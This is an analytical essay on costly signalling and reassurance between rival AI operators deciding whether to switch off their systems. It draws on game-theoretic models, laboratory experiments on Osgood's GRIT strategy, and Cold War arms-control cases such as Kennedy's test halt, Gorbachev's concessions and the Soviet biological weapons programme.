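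Either way, for each unit of the remaining stakes, an exploiting operator gains 8/3, or about 2.7, more than it would if both ran, down from 4 with only two rounds. A trustworthy operator still gains 3, which is now the larger gain, so Kydd's condition holds at every level of trust. When t is 0.3, the smallest revealing first step falls from 48 to 38 per cent. When t is only 0.05, a first step of 12 per cent separates the types, whereas no first step could with two rounds. At that level of trust, however, a trustworthy operator's expected payoff rises only from 1 to about 1.04, because its rival is probably exploiting.

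The model supports the series of steps in Osgood's plan more than the small size of each step. It gives less support to continuing when the rival doesn't respond. In the separating equilibrium, only an exploiting rival runs in round one, so a trustworthy operator should give up immediately if its rival runs then. Continuing makes sense if a trustworthy rival might have missed the announcement, or might need several months to persuade its board or cabinet. Osgood was writing about governments, which often need that long.

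### Sunk costs and tied hands

Stopping early is only one way to make a signal costly. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, divides costly signals into two kinds. A leader sinks costs by taking an action, such as mobilising troops, that is expensive at the time whatever happens later. A leader ties hands by arranging to be penalised later if they fail to carry out a threat or commitment, for instance by making a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking. Fearon calls these political penalties audience costs.

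The second idea goes back to Thomas Schelling's work in the 1950s. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) recounts that the United States had taken on security commitments around the world and needed others to believe it would fight to honor them. Schelling proposed that a state limit its own freedom to back out.

In the equilibria of Fearon's models, leaders don't bluff with either kind of signal. But he was mainly concerned with showing resolve, and sunk costs work less well for showing restraint. A state that cares more about a disputed territory will usually pay more to convince its rival that it would fight, so high spending is evidence of resolve. With reassurance, an exploiting operator may be willing to pay more than a trustworthy one. In the example, persuading a trustworthy rival to stop is worth 3 to a trustworthy operator and 4 to an exploiting one. Giving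 a large sum to charity therefore wouldn't prove A's sincerity, because an exploiting A would be willing to give even more.

A sunk cost can reassure only if it burdens an exploiting type more than other types. Yoder and Haynes give the example of cutting military investment, which deprives an expansionist state of its means of expanding but takes much less from a state that had no such plans. They also list giving up easy opportunities to expand and buying mainly defensive equipment. In each case, the reassurance comes from what the state can no longer do, which may have little to do with the price.

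Tied hands can work even if they reveal nothing about preferences. Suppose B accepts a penalty that applies if it runs after A has stopped. If the penalty is 1, an exploiting B will accept it and then break its promise, because running alone is worth 5 − 1 = 4 and a joint stop is worth only 3. If the penalty is more than 2, even an exploiting B would rather stop. It would also accept the penalty in advance, since it prefers a joint stop to both running. A therefore can't tell from B's acceptance whether B is trustworthy, but A has less need to know.

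The penalty has to depend on A's conduct as well as B's. If B were penalized for running even when A ran too, A could keep its system on and leave B to choose between stopping alone and being penalized. A trustworthy B that doubted A would refuse such terms, and its refusal could look like bad faith even though B might only be afraid.

### When rivals disagree about what restraint is

So far, A and B have each known what the other would count as a friendly act. In diplomacy, states don't always know this. In *Offsetting Uncertainty*, Haynes and Yoder point out that whether a policy looks cooperative can depend on what the observer wants. They model a state that doesn't know its rival's preferences, so it can't tell which of its actions would please the rival.

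Haynes and Yoder find that doubt on both sides makes trust easier to establish. To deceive its rival, a state has to know what the rival would like to see. If it doesn't, a false display might do as much harm as good, so the state might as well pursue its real aims. The rival can then learn those aims from what the state does. Haynes and Yoder apply this argument to the split between China and the Soviet Union.

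An AI company might be in this position when deciding whether to publish how its model works. One competitor might welcome publication as a way of sharing power, while another might object that it spreads a dangerous technology. A company that didn't know which kind it faced would have little reason to publish just to make a good impression, so its choice would be fairly reliable evidence of its views.

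Switching off is a much less promising case. Every type of operator in the example does better if its rival stops, and everybody knows this, so an exploiting operator knows exactly which act to imitate. *Mutual Uncertainty and Credible Communication*, also by Yoder and Haynes, likewise limits the result to issues where states are unsure what the other will regard as cooperative. Mutual doubt about whether the other side would exploit a stop is different and remains an obstacle.

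### The trouble with strict reciprocity

An operator that doubts its rival could reward restraint with restraint and punish its absence, hoping both to encourage good behaviour and to learn whether the rival can be trusted. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* (2024) argues that these two aims conflict. The more reliably a state rewards cooperation, the stronger a hostile state's incentive to cooperate, and the less that cooperation reveals about its intentions. A less reciprocal policy makes cooperation a more credible signal, but gives up the short-term benefits of getting hostile states to behave well. The article illustrates this tradeoff with British foreign policy before the First World War.

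The same conflict appears in the two-round example. Suppose t is 0.3 and the first step is 40 per cent of the stakes. If two first-round stops always led trustworthy operators to stop jointly in round two, an exploiting operator would expect 1.68 from imitating a trustworthy one and 1.48 from running at once. It would therefore imitate, and the first step would not separate trustworthy operators from exploiting ones.

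Suppose A and B agree in advance that, after two first-round stops, they will toss a coin to decide whether to attempt a second stop or go back to running. This halves the exploiting operator's chance of finding a victim in round two. Its expected payoff from imitating a trustworthy operator falls to 1.32, so it runs at once. A trustworthy operator still prefers to stop, because it expects 1.35 from stopping and 1.24 from running. A 40 per cent step is now believable, but half of all trustworthy pairs will go back to running even though each operator knows that the other would have stopped.

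Operators could avoid this waste by taking a larger first step, if they had enough trust to risk one. The coin toss is useful mainly to operators who can't risk that much, or whose systems are hard to switch off for long.

### Could a rival stop only to lull the other?

An exploiting operator might switch off for a while so that its rival relaxes, then switch back on at the worst moment for the rival. States have similar incentives. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) describes a situation in which states that are resolved to fight act as if they aren't, to catch the other side unprepared. In most signalling models, unresolved states want to imitate resolved ones instead. Trager also cites Ritter's research on states that keep alliances secret. A public alliance would be a better deterrent, but it would also give adversaries a reason to take countermeasures.

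An operator can lose little by pretending to be irresolute. If it switches off to deceive its rival, it gives up exploitation for the whole of the first step and risks stopping alone. With t at 0.3, the deception is worth attempting when the first step is 20 per cent, as the earlier figures show, but not when it is 60 per cent, because an exploiting operator then expects 1.42 from stopping first and 1.72 from running at once. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a brief stop, but a much weaker reason to distrust one that covers most of the period in which running alone would benefit an operator.

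Surprise can make the deception more attractive. If A would need months to restart its system and B only hours, B might gain far more from running alone in round two than in round one. If the payoff from running alone in round two were 8 instead of 5, the smallest step that exploiting types wouldn't imitate would rise from 48 to 62 per cent. If the payoff were 11, that step would be larger than any a trustworthy operator would risk, and the signal would fail. Yoder and Haynes cite later models in which reassurance remains possible in theory while the balance of power is shifting, but a large enough reward for surprise would still prevent the two-round scheme from working.

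An exploiting operator might also run a second system in secret and so give up little or nothing in round one. The calculation would then no longer apply, because in the model each side can see whether the other has stopped.

Lulling is most likely to succeed when the operators already trust each other fairly well. Suppose t is 0.6, so that a trustworthy operator would stop without further evidence. If half the stakes are in round one, an exploiting operator expects 3.2 from stopping and then cheating, against 3.0 from running at once. Every operator therefore stops in round one, and four in ten trustworthy operators then stop alone in round two. Putting 60 per cent of the stakes in round one would have exposed the exploiting operators at the start.

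Yet a trustworthy operator would be better off with the smaller step. Its expected payoff is 3.2 when half the stakes are in round one, because even an exploiting rival stops for that half, but only 2.56 with the 60 per cent step, because an exploiting rival then keeps its system running from the start. A trustworthy operator may therefore reasonably accept a stop that it suspects is partly a trick, provided it can withstand being cheated later and gains enough from having both systems off in the meantime.

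## Do people send and read signals as the theory predicts?

In theory, a first step of the right size lets two trustworthy operators recognise each other. Real people may be too frightened to take that step, or may be unconvinced when a rival takes it. Psychologists and political scientists have tested both possibilities, mostly with students and members of the public. Participants played abstract games for points or small sums, took part in simulated arms races, or judged threats between imaginary countries. None had to decide whether to switch off an AI system. Experimenters usually call the two moves in these games cooperating and defecting, which correspond to stopping and running.

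### Opening with unconditional cooperation

In a 1987 experiment, Plous had participants play either a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual dilemma against one of two strategies. The Status Quo strategy matched the participant's own moves. The Disarmament Initiatives strategy cooperated unconditionally for a period, then switched to matching. Status Quo kept participants' behavior, attitudes and emotions competitive in both games. Disarmament Initiatives produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma.

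The structure of the two games suggests why. In a perceptual dilemma, a participant defects out of mistrust. An opponent that matches the participant's moves will defect in return, which looks like the hostility the participant expected, so the participant sees no evidence against the mistaken belief. An opponent that keeps cooperating while the participant defects is much harder to mistake for a greedy one. In a prisoner's dilemma, more trust would not change the participant's best move, so the only selfish reason to cooperate is that the opponent will later start matching.

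This is useful for an operator that does not know which game it is in. Suppose A is trustworthy, both systems are running, and A can't tell whether B is greedy or frightened. A switches off for the first tenth of the period at stake, whatever B does, and switches back on if B has not agreed to stop by then. With the payoffs used so far (4 for a joint stop, 1 if both run and 0 for stopping alone), A gets 0.9 if B never stops and 3.6 if B joins it for the other nine tenths, compared with 1 if both run throughout. Stopping first is therefore worth trying if A sees at least about a 4 per cent chance that it will persuade B to stop. The chance would have to be higher if B might pretend to agree and then cheat, or if A could not win back its customers afterwards.

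Kydd's model implies that B should not be so easily reassured, because an A that intends to exploit B could also bear any loss from the same opening move. Plous's participants still responded to unconditional cooperation, at least when they had wanted to cooperate from the start.

### Kydd's model in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's two-round model directly at Purdue University, with 321 participants, nearly all of them undergraduates. Over 18 sessions they collected 8,046 observations. Each session repeated the game between 24 and 43 times, with new random pairs and randomly assigned types. These were the payoffs in the second round:

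| Outcome for the player | Trustworthy type | Exploiting type |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| Player defects alone | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Both defect | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| Player cooperates alone | $0 | $0 |

First-round payoffs were the same amounts multiplied by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2, so the first round accounted for between 17 and 67 per cent of the total stakes. Players knew their own type but only the probability that their partner was trustworthy, which was one third, one half or two thirds. After seeing their partner's first move, they guessed the partner's type and said how confident they were, earning 50 cents if the guess was right. Then they played the second round.

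Yoder and Haynes chose a design that favours cooperation, because a theory that fails in the best conditions is unlikely to do well in worse ones. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the model predicts that every pair of trustworthy players will cooperate in the second round.

The effects were in the predicted directions. Trustworthy pairs were most likely to end up cooperating when the first round had a moderate share of the stakes. When the first-round stakes were lowest, exploiting players often cooperated too, and fewer than 60 per cent of the players who cooperated were trustworthy. At the highest stakes, nearly 85 per cent of cooperators were trustworthy, but many trustworthy players did not dare to cooperate. A partner's cooperation raised participants' trust more when the first round was worth more, and made trustworthy players more willing to cooperate in the second.

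Trustworthy pairs cooperated less often than the model predicts. With trust at two thirds, it predicts that all of them will cooperate in the second round, but at most 54 per cent did at any level of stakes. Averaged over the three levels of trust, the highest rate was just over 40 per cent. With trust at one third, trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate between 60 and 80 per cent of the time even at middling stakes. A pair fails if either player defects, so these figures overstate how suspicious individuals were. If the two players' choices were independent, a rate of 54 per cent for pairs would mean that about 73 per cent of individuals cooperated. The rate for pairs still matters for switching off AI, because a joint stop needs both operators.

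Some caution made sense, because a player who expects others to be irrationally fearful has less reason to cooperate. Yoder and Haynes allowed for this by calculating the best move given how participants actually behaved. Even when that move was to cooperate in the first round, trustworthy players defected 43 per cent of the time. In one high-trust condition, cooperating in the first round had an expected payoff of 91 cents, compared with 65 cents for defecting.

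Risk aversion may explain some of this, but the defectors also misread their partners. After seeing a partner cooperate, they raised their estimate of the chance that the partner was trustworthy by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 25 points for players who had cooperated. They guessed the partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for cooperators. Yoder and Haynes conclude that some but not all people think as offensive realists say states must. Players' behaviour hardly changed with practice during a session.

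Mistrust is probably not the whole explanation. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026), participants knew they were playing a computer that would cooperate until they defected once, and would then defect for good. Only 1 to 3 per cent behaved exactly as rational choice theory predicts, and only 3 to 8 per cent did so at least 95 per cent of the time. People who stray that far from the theory with nobody to mistrust will presumably stray from it in Kydd's game too. But general confusion would not explain why the defectors' errors tended towards suspicion.

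Exploiting players also cooperated less than predicted. When trust is high and the first round is small, the model predicts that they will all cooperate at first so that they can cheat later, but many defected immediately. A first-round stop therefore helped distinguish exploiting players from others even where the model predicts it would not. Exploiting operators may be less likely to switch off to falsely reassure a rival than the calculations suggest, although a company might be more patient than a student playing for a dollar.

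### Announcing a step and carrying it out

Yoder and Haynes's participants could not talk and changed partners with each new game, whereas Osgood's GRIT plan relies on announcements and on persistence with one rival. The psychologist Svenn Lindskold and his colleagues at Ohio University tested GRIT in 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against a simulated player. In most of them, this player cooperated half the time for ten rounds, followed a particular strategy for the next ten, and always cooperated in the last ten. When following GRIT, it announced conciliatory moves, carried them out, and retaliated to some extent against exploitation.

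Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983), in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, first sorted 87 people into cooperators and competitors. During the middle ten rounds, both groups responded cooperatively to GRIT, but neither did so to simple matching or to constant cooperation. The competitors responded to GRIT even though they rated people in general as more competitive and untruthful than the cooperators did, which might have led them to dismiss the announcements. Stone and colleagues (1996), in *Response of Cooperators and Competitors in a Simulated Arms-Race*, had 40 participants play a game with six possible moves and also found that both cooperators and competitors responded to GRIT.

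Two differences may explain why constant cooperation failed for Lindskold and colleagues even though Plous's successful strategy opened with it. Lindskold and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma, where a player who always cooperates is easy to exploit, and Plous also found his opening less effective in that game. After the opening, his strategy switched to matching, so the other player could no longer gain by exploiting it. Matching alone failed in both experiments.

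The wording of the announcement also mattered. In Lindskold and Finch (1981), *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*, 48 participants received one of two handwritten notes after the tenth round, or no note. One note said in effect that the sender would cooperate if the participant did. The other said that the sender would cooperate, because that was how both would get the most points. Both notes led to more cooperation than no note, but the unconditional one had a larger effect, especially in the last ten rounds, when the sender was easiest to exploit. Hassabis's answer at Davos, that he would support a pause if every other company agreed, was closer to the conditional note.

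An operator that commits itself unconditionally may have to move first and hope that its rival follows. *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979) had 96 participants choose before, after or at the same time as a simulated player. Those who chose second could see that the simulated player had cooperated and take advantage of it without risk. They still cooperated more when it followed GRIT than when it cooperated half the time, and the difference lasted into the final ten rounds, when the simulated player no longer retaliated.

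These results are more hopeful than the theory. If both players know when a prisoner's dilemma will end, a selfish player has no reason to cooperate in the last round, therefore none in the round before, and so on back to the start. The results are also more hopeful than Yoder and Haynes's, but the experiments differ in ways that favour GRIT. Lindskold's participants had many rounds in which to watch the same player keep its word, whereas Yoder and Haynes's saw only a single first move. The simulated player also followed a programme, so being exploited could not scare it into giving up on conciliation, and the GRIT version was not designed to deceive. Lindskold's experiments therefore show how people respond to sustained conciliation, but not whether a frightened board or cabinet would sustain it.

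### What the sender pays and what the receiver notices

A costly signal can fail to influence receivers even when it is informative. *Are Costly Signals More Credible* (Quek 2016) reports three controlled experiments on sunk costs. Quek randomly gave some senders high resolve, meaning that they had more reason to carry out a threat. As the theory predicts, these senders were more likely to sink costs, so the signal did indicate resolve. But receivers were as likely to give way without it as with it.

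The size of the cost may explain the receivers' indifference. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) points out that the earlier games used a cost of 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. Quek compared costs of 0, 2 and 10 in four survey experiments with 1,707 American adults. Respondents read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory, and rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

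| Kind of cost to X | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk: paid already, never recovered | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands: due later, only if X backs down | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalments: due over time, whatever X does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible: paid already, returned if X carries out the threat | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

In the first three rows, a low cost was no more convincing than no cost. This may be because, as Fearon had suggested, a half-hearted signal reveals how little the sender is willing to pay. A low cost made the signal more convincing only when the cost was reducible, and Quek suggests that this is because people find it natural for a sender to want its money back.

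This result is weaker evidence than it first appears that a refundable deposit would be a cheap way for an AI operator to back a promise to switch off. Reducible costs and tied hands leave X in the same financial position, since in both cases X ends up paying only if it backs down. Respondents rated the two about equally at low cost (4.04 and 4.18) and at high cost (4.95 and 4.91). The difference between them lies in the no-cost versions, which describe the same free threat in different words but scored 3.11 and 4.45, a larger gap than most of the changes in cost produced.

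Instalments are the nearest equivalent to a long shutdown, because an operator that switches off for a year loses its revenue month by month. They were also the weakest signal in the study. Even a high cost paid in instalments was not significantly more convincing than no cost. People may discount future losses or suspect that the sender will find a way to avoid them. If they treat restraint the same way, an operator that announces a year-long shutdown will get little credit at first and more as the months pass.

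In another experiment, reported in *Real-effort and Communication*, Bradley (2024) varied how much effort a promise took to make. Recipients trusted the more laborious promises more often, although the people who made them were not significantly more trustworthy. When asked, the recipients did not believe that the laborious promises were more reliable, so they may simply have wanted to reward the effort. Quek's receivers, by contrast, ignored a signal that was informative. Quek studied threats rather than promises, and people may be more willing to reward effort than to give in to pressure.

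### Receivers who have already made up their minds

Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020), in *The Price of Peace*, criticise the usual models for treating the cost of a signal as a property of the signal alone. People tend to accept information that fits their wider beliefs and dismiss information that doesn't, so two observers may disagree about how much the same conciliatory act cost and what it proves.

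Suppose two directors of company A watch B switch off part of its system. Beforehand, one thought there was a 60 per cent chance that B was trustworthy, and the other thought 20 per cent. If both consider the act four times as likely from a trustworthy operator as from an exploiting one, their estimates rise to 86 and 50 per cent. But if the more doubtful director suspects a trick and considers the act only one and a half times as likely from a trustworthy operator, that director's estimate rises to just 27 per cent. The gap between the two directors then grows from 40 points to 59, although both have moved in B's favour.

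Receivers may also need stronger evidence to believe that a rival is friendly than to believe that it is hostile. *Quick on the Draw* describes a survey experiment with a representative sample of the American public. Respondents saw it as credible evidence of aggression when another state mobilised a small part of its army, but did not see it as conciliatory when the state withdrew even a large part. This is partly reasonable, since a state can send its troops back and a hostile one may withdraw them as a ruse, but the imbalance is severe. An AI operator that had switched on new capacity might have to switch off far more to make its rival feel as safe as before.

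Lindskold's participants were much easier to win over than the survey respondents. They had seen a player announce several friendly moves and keep its word, while the respondents judged a single gesture by a country they had no dealings with. The respondents also lost nothing by staying suspicious, whereas players in a prisoner's dilemma earn less if both keep defecting than if both cooperate.

Operators seldom leave such judgements to one person. In a large experiment, Kertzer and his co-authors found that groups began with significantly higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised them less when new information arrived. So first impressions may matter more in a committee than any later signal. Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, found that GRIT worked as well with groups as with individuals, and worked better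 with both than silent matching or deceitful announcements. But they tested only about eight groups on each of four strategies, too few to detect a modest difference. Their groups also acted repeatedly against a player that kept cooperating, so stubbornness had time to wear off.

### From students to boards and cabinets

There is little evidence on people with real authority, and most of it concerns threats. Quek cites a 2018 study by Keren Yarhi-Milo, Jonathan Renshon and Kertzer in which an elite sample responded to costly signals much as a national sample did. Unlike in Quek's first experiments, both sunk costs and tied hands made threats more credible. Participants in the 2018 study judged a written scenario, while receivers in Quek's games had to decide whether to give way. A chief executive could likewise find a rival's shutdown credible and still not be ready to follow it.

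Yoder and Haynes discuss a less encouraging comparison, an experiment by Alex Mintz and colleagues in which military officers gathered less information than students and were more reluctant to do nothing. *Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on how policymakers judge an adversary's reassurance signals, argues that costly signaling theory cannot explain which signals they believe.

Yoder and Haynes expect the directions of their effects to hold for policymakers, who presumably reason at least as well as undergraduates. They are less sure about the sizes, since better reasoning might bring leaders' behaviour closer to the model's predictions. That seems fair. A medium-sized first step probably reveals more than a token one and frightens off fewer trustworthy operators than a very large one. But the 54 per cent success rate, like the other percentages from these games, is not a sound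 basis for planning. Larger stakes give people a reason to think harder, but also more to fear. A participant in the Purdue experiment who cooperated alone lost a few cents and met a new partner minutes later, while an AI company in the same position could lose customers for good.

Participants in the laboratory also avoided several obstacles that real operators face. Yoder and Haynes told them the exact payoffs and the exact chance that a partner was trustworthy, and showed them truthfully what the partner had done. Two AI operators would have to estimate the payoffs and each other's trustworthiness, and each might suspect the other of keeping a second system running. Pilisuk (1984), in *Experimenting with the Arms Race*, used a game that included some of this difficulty. Players could ask to inspect each other's arms before moving, refuse an inspection, or launch a surprise attack. Pilisuk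 studied how they used inspections to signal their intentions.

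## What happened when governments signalled restraint with weapons?

Governments that feared a nuclear war had stronger reasons than any laboratory participant to study a rival's signals carefully. Three Cold War cases ended very differently. The Soviet Union responded to an American halt to nuclear tests within weeks, American officials doubted Soviet restraint for years, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ weapons after the United States gave up its own. Comparing them requires knowing what each government gave up, who could see it, whether a government seeking to exploit its rival could have borne the same loss, how the rival interpreted it and what followed. All three concern weapons or weapons tests, and none involved switching off anything like a running AI system.

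### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests

In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, President John F. Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, he offered the halt as a sign of good faith. He also announced talks in Moscow on a treaty to ban all nuclear tests.

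The Soviet Union could check that Kennedy had kept his word, because explosions in the open air spread radioactive debris that other countries can detect. But the United States gave up little by halting these tests. It kept its weapons and could still test underground, and the Belfer Center notes that Kennedy could have reversed such steps without major harm to American security. A president who planned to exploit Soviet restraint could have made the same announcement, so in theory the Soviet Union should have learned very little about Kennedy from it.

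The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, nevertheless responded warmly. His government broadcast a translation of the entire speech, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, and in July he told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. Ten days after the speech, negotiators agreed to set up a crisis hotline between the two capitals. The Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech* recounts that on 25 July the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in outer space. The Belfer Center adds that the superpowers also made reciprocal cuts in defence budgets, troops in Central Europe and production of nuclear weapons material.

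Khrushchev may not have needed much persuading. About seven months before the speech, he had written to Kennedy that the time had come to end nuclear tests "once and for all", according to American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013). The University of Groningen's *Efforts Toward World Peace* notes that some observers traced his willingness to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. If they were right, Kennedy needed the halt only to convince Khrushchev that this was the moment to act, not to prove himself trustworthy.

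The two governments banned only the tests that each could detect the other carrying out. They had set out to ban all tests, but the treaty left out underground ones, which can be mistaken for earthquakes, because they couldn't agree on inspections. In his address *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy told Americans that the treaty was "not a unilateral moratorium", but he acknowledged that it would neither reduce stockpiles nor halt the production of weapons, and that any country could withdraw if its supreme interests were at risk.

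### Gorbachev and the charge of propaganda

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, faced a more doubtful audience. Within weeks he announced a freeze on deploying medium-range nuclear missiles in Europe. President Ronald Reagan viewed it as an Easter propaganda ploy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan 'Disappointed' by Soviets but Is Still Hopeful*. *The Russian Easter Overture*, an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, pointed out that the freeze would leave the Soviet Union ahead by ten to one. With that lead, even a Soviet leader who hoped to dominate Europe could have offered the freeze gladly.

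That summer Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, and Time's *Disarming Tiff* reported that its officials treated the refusal as a propaganda problem that they hoped would soon fade. They became more interested in December, when Gorbachev offered to admit American inspectors if the United States joined the halt. Time noted that the Soviet Union had refused for 25 years to let foreigners into its most sensitive military sites. A state that meant to exploit its rival's restraint could easily stop testing for a few months, but it would find it much harder to let the rival inspect its sites.

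Interest did not lead to agreement. In March 1986 Reagan again rejected a mutual test ban, and Gorbachev promised not to test before the United States did, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't* reported. Gorbachev extended the halt again in August, and an American government analysis (Reagan Library, 1986) judged that he was mainly trying to appeal to Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. But distrust may not have been the main obstacle. A White House spokesman had said in March that nuclear weapons would remain an important part of the American deterrent. If the administration wanted to keep testing whatever the Soviet Union did, the two sides were in deadlock and no signal would have helped. The United States never joined the halt, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

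Gorbachev also misjudged how Americans had received his January 1986 proposal to abolish nuclear weapons. He got no quick answer and always believed that the West had dismissed the plan as propaganda. He asked visiting American congressmen why nobody would test his intentions by accepting it. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that Reagan's first reaction in his diary was positive and that he had ordered a serious study of the plan. A prompt private reply could have corrected Gorbachev's mistaken second-order belief.

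### From the missile treaty to the troop cuts

In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating ground-launched missiles with ranges of about 300 to 3,400 miles. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed more than 2,600 of them, with the Soviet Union destroying over twice as many as the United States, according to the Center for History and New Media. Destroying missiles is harder to reverse than halting tests, because a government can end a halt in a day but has to rebuild the missiles. American inspectors could also watch the destruction. Most of the proposals for still more intrusive inspections came from the Soviets, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019).

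Some Americans remained suspicious. In September 1987, the Los Angeles Times commentary *Gorbachev's European Gamble* described the coming treaty as a first step in a larger effort to divide NATO and rid Europe of nuclear weapons.

Gorbachev then turned to conventional forces in Europe, where the Soviet Union had far larger armies than NATO. A record from the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, in a National Security Archive collection shows that he did so after talking with the American senators Sam Nunn and Carl Levin. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw many soldiers and weapons from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. According to the National Security Archive, CIA estimates from before and after the speech show how much it surprised American officials.

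An expansionist leader would have been reluctant to give up these forces, although the Soviet Union would still have more conventional forces in Europe than NATO after the cuts. Some members of George H. W. Bush's incoming administration suspected a scheme to separate the United States from its allies, according to the introduction to the Center for History and New Media's *National Intelligence Council Memorandum, Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals*. *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, warned that the cuts "could be largely empty or very significant" and called for details and tangible signs. American intelligence agencies could look for those signs, and they tracked the withdrawals as they happened. Even so, the National Security Archive estimates that Bush's hesitation lost at least a year of possible arms reductions.

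### What changed American minds?

Kydd applies his model of reassurance to Gorbachev, arguing in his 2005 book that Gorbachev behaved as an expansionist leader would not have, and that his steps to disengage from Europe eventually persuaded even very suspicious observers. The sequence of events fits the model fairly well. American officials dismissed the missile freeze and the testing halt, which a government planning to exploit its rival could also have adopted with little sacrifice, and took more notice as the concessions grew. But inspections, meetings between the leaders and the number of concessions also increased over the same years, so we can't tell from the record how much the size of each step mattered.

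The main alternative explanation is Soviet economic decline. Gorbachev wanted to reform an economy that could no longer bear the cost of the arms race, so he had reason to cut his forces whatever he thought of the United States. This would have made the cuts weaker evidence of his intentions, because a leader who meant to exploit the other side might also have made them if he was short of money.

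Both accounts could be true, because economic decline explains why Gorbachev wanted to cut the Soviet army and Kydd's model explains why Americans might have believed him. Americans also had less to fear from a smaller army even if Gorbachev only wanted to save money.

Many American conservatives preferred a third explanation, that Reagan's military build-up had forced the Soviet Union to give way. The White House credited the missile treaty to Reagan's steadfastness and to a proposal he first made in 1981 (Reagan Library, 1988). The historian Lawrence Wittner notes in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Gorbachev and two of his senior colleagues denied that American military power had intimidated them, though they would hardly have wanted to admit it.

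Scholars also disagree about how much the two sides trusted each other by the end of the Cold War. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, describes the end of the Cold War as a story of growing trust. In his chapter *The End of the Cold War*, the offensive realist Sebastian Rosato asks whether the two sides ever became confident of each other's intentions. The Bush administration still had doubts after nearly four years of Soviet concessions, which suggests that uncertainty lasted a long time. *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999) accepts that Gorbachev's use of GRIT, Osgood's plan of announced concessions, helped end the military conflict, but adds that the Cold War was about more than the military balance.

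### The renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, which use bacteria, viruses or toxins to harm people, animals or crops. The arms-control specialist Raymond Zilinskas recounts in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016) that the United States destroyed its stocks in front of American and foreign journalists. In April 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. But some time between 1969 and 1971 the Soviet leadership had decided to use genetic engineering to modernise its own programme, which dated from the 1920s. The Soviet Union then secretly ran the world's largest biological weapons programme for about twenty years.

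Journalists could watch the Army destroy germ bombs but couldn't establish that no others existed. Vaccine research uses much of the same equipment as weapons research, and the convention provided for no inspections. Britain's draft had included verification and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union deleted both, according to slides the historian Milton Leitenberg prepared for CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland. Four Soviet officials toured former American weapons buildings in August 1972, but their leader complained that the visit was superficial. By then the Soviet Union had already decided to expand its own germ weapons programme.

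A government planning to exploit its rival could also have taken Nixon's step without giving up much, since his advisers had told him that biological weapons were impractical and he still had nuclear ones. The closure may have encouraged some restraint in Moscow. Zilinskas thinks it might have strengthened the view of certain officials there who already considered germ weapons useless, but they lost the argument.

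### Did Soviet officials disbelieve Nixon?

Many people inside the Soviet programme seem to have thought that Nixon was lying. Ken Alibek, who was deputy head of its ostensibly civilian branch until he left for the United States in 1992, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman 1999), "We didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement." When the US Army kept a small medical unit at its former weapons centre to work on defence, he and his colleagues thought it was a cover. But Alibek was about 19 in 1969, so he is a better witness to what officers believed later than to why leaders made the original decision. Former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that they all had to attend briefings where the KGB told them that the United States was still developing germ weapons. Some found the briefings crude, but Zilinskas thinks that military scientists and planners may have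 believed them.

Zilinskas and Alibek both think that the Soviet intelligence chiefs must have realised that the American programme had ended, though neither has documentary proof. What the chiefs told the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, is unknown. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals win funding.

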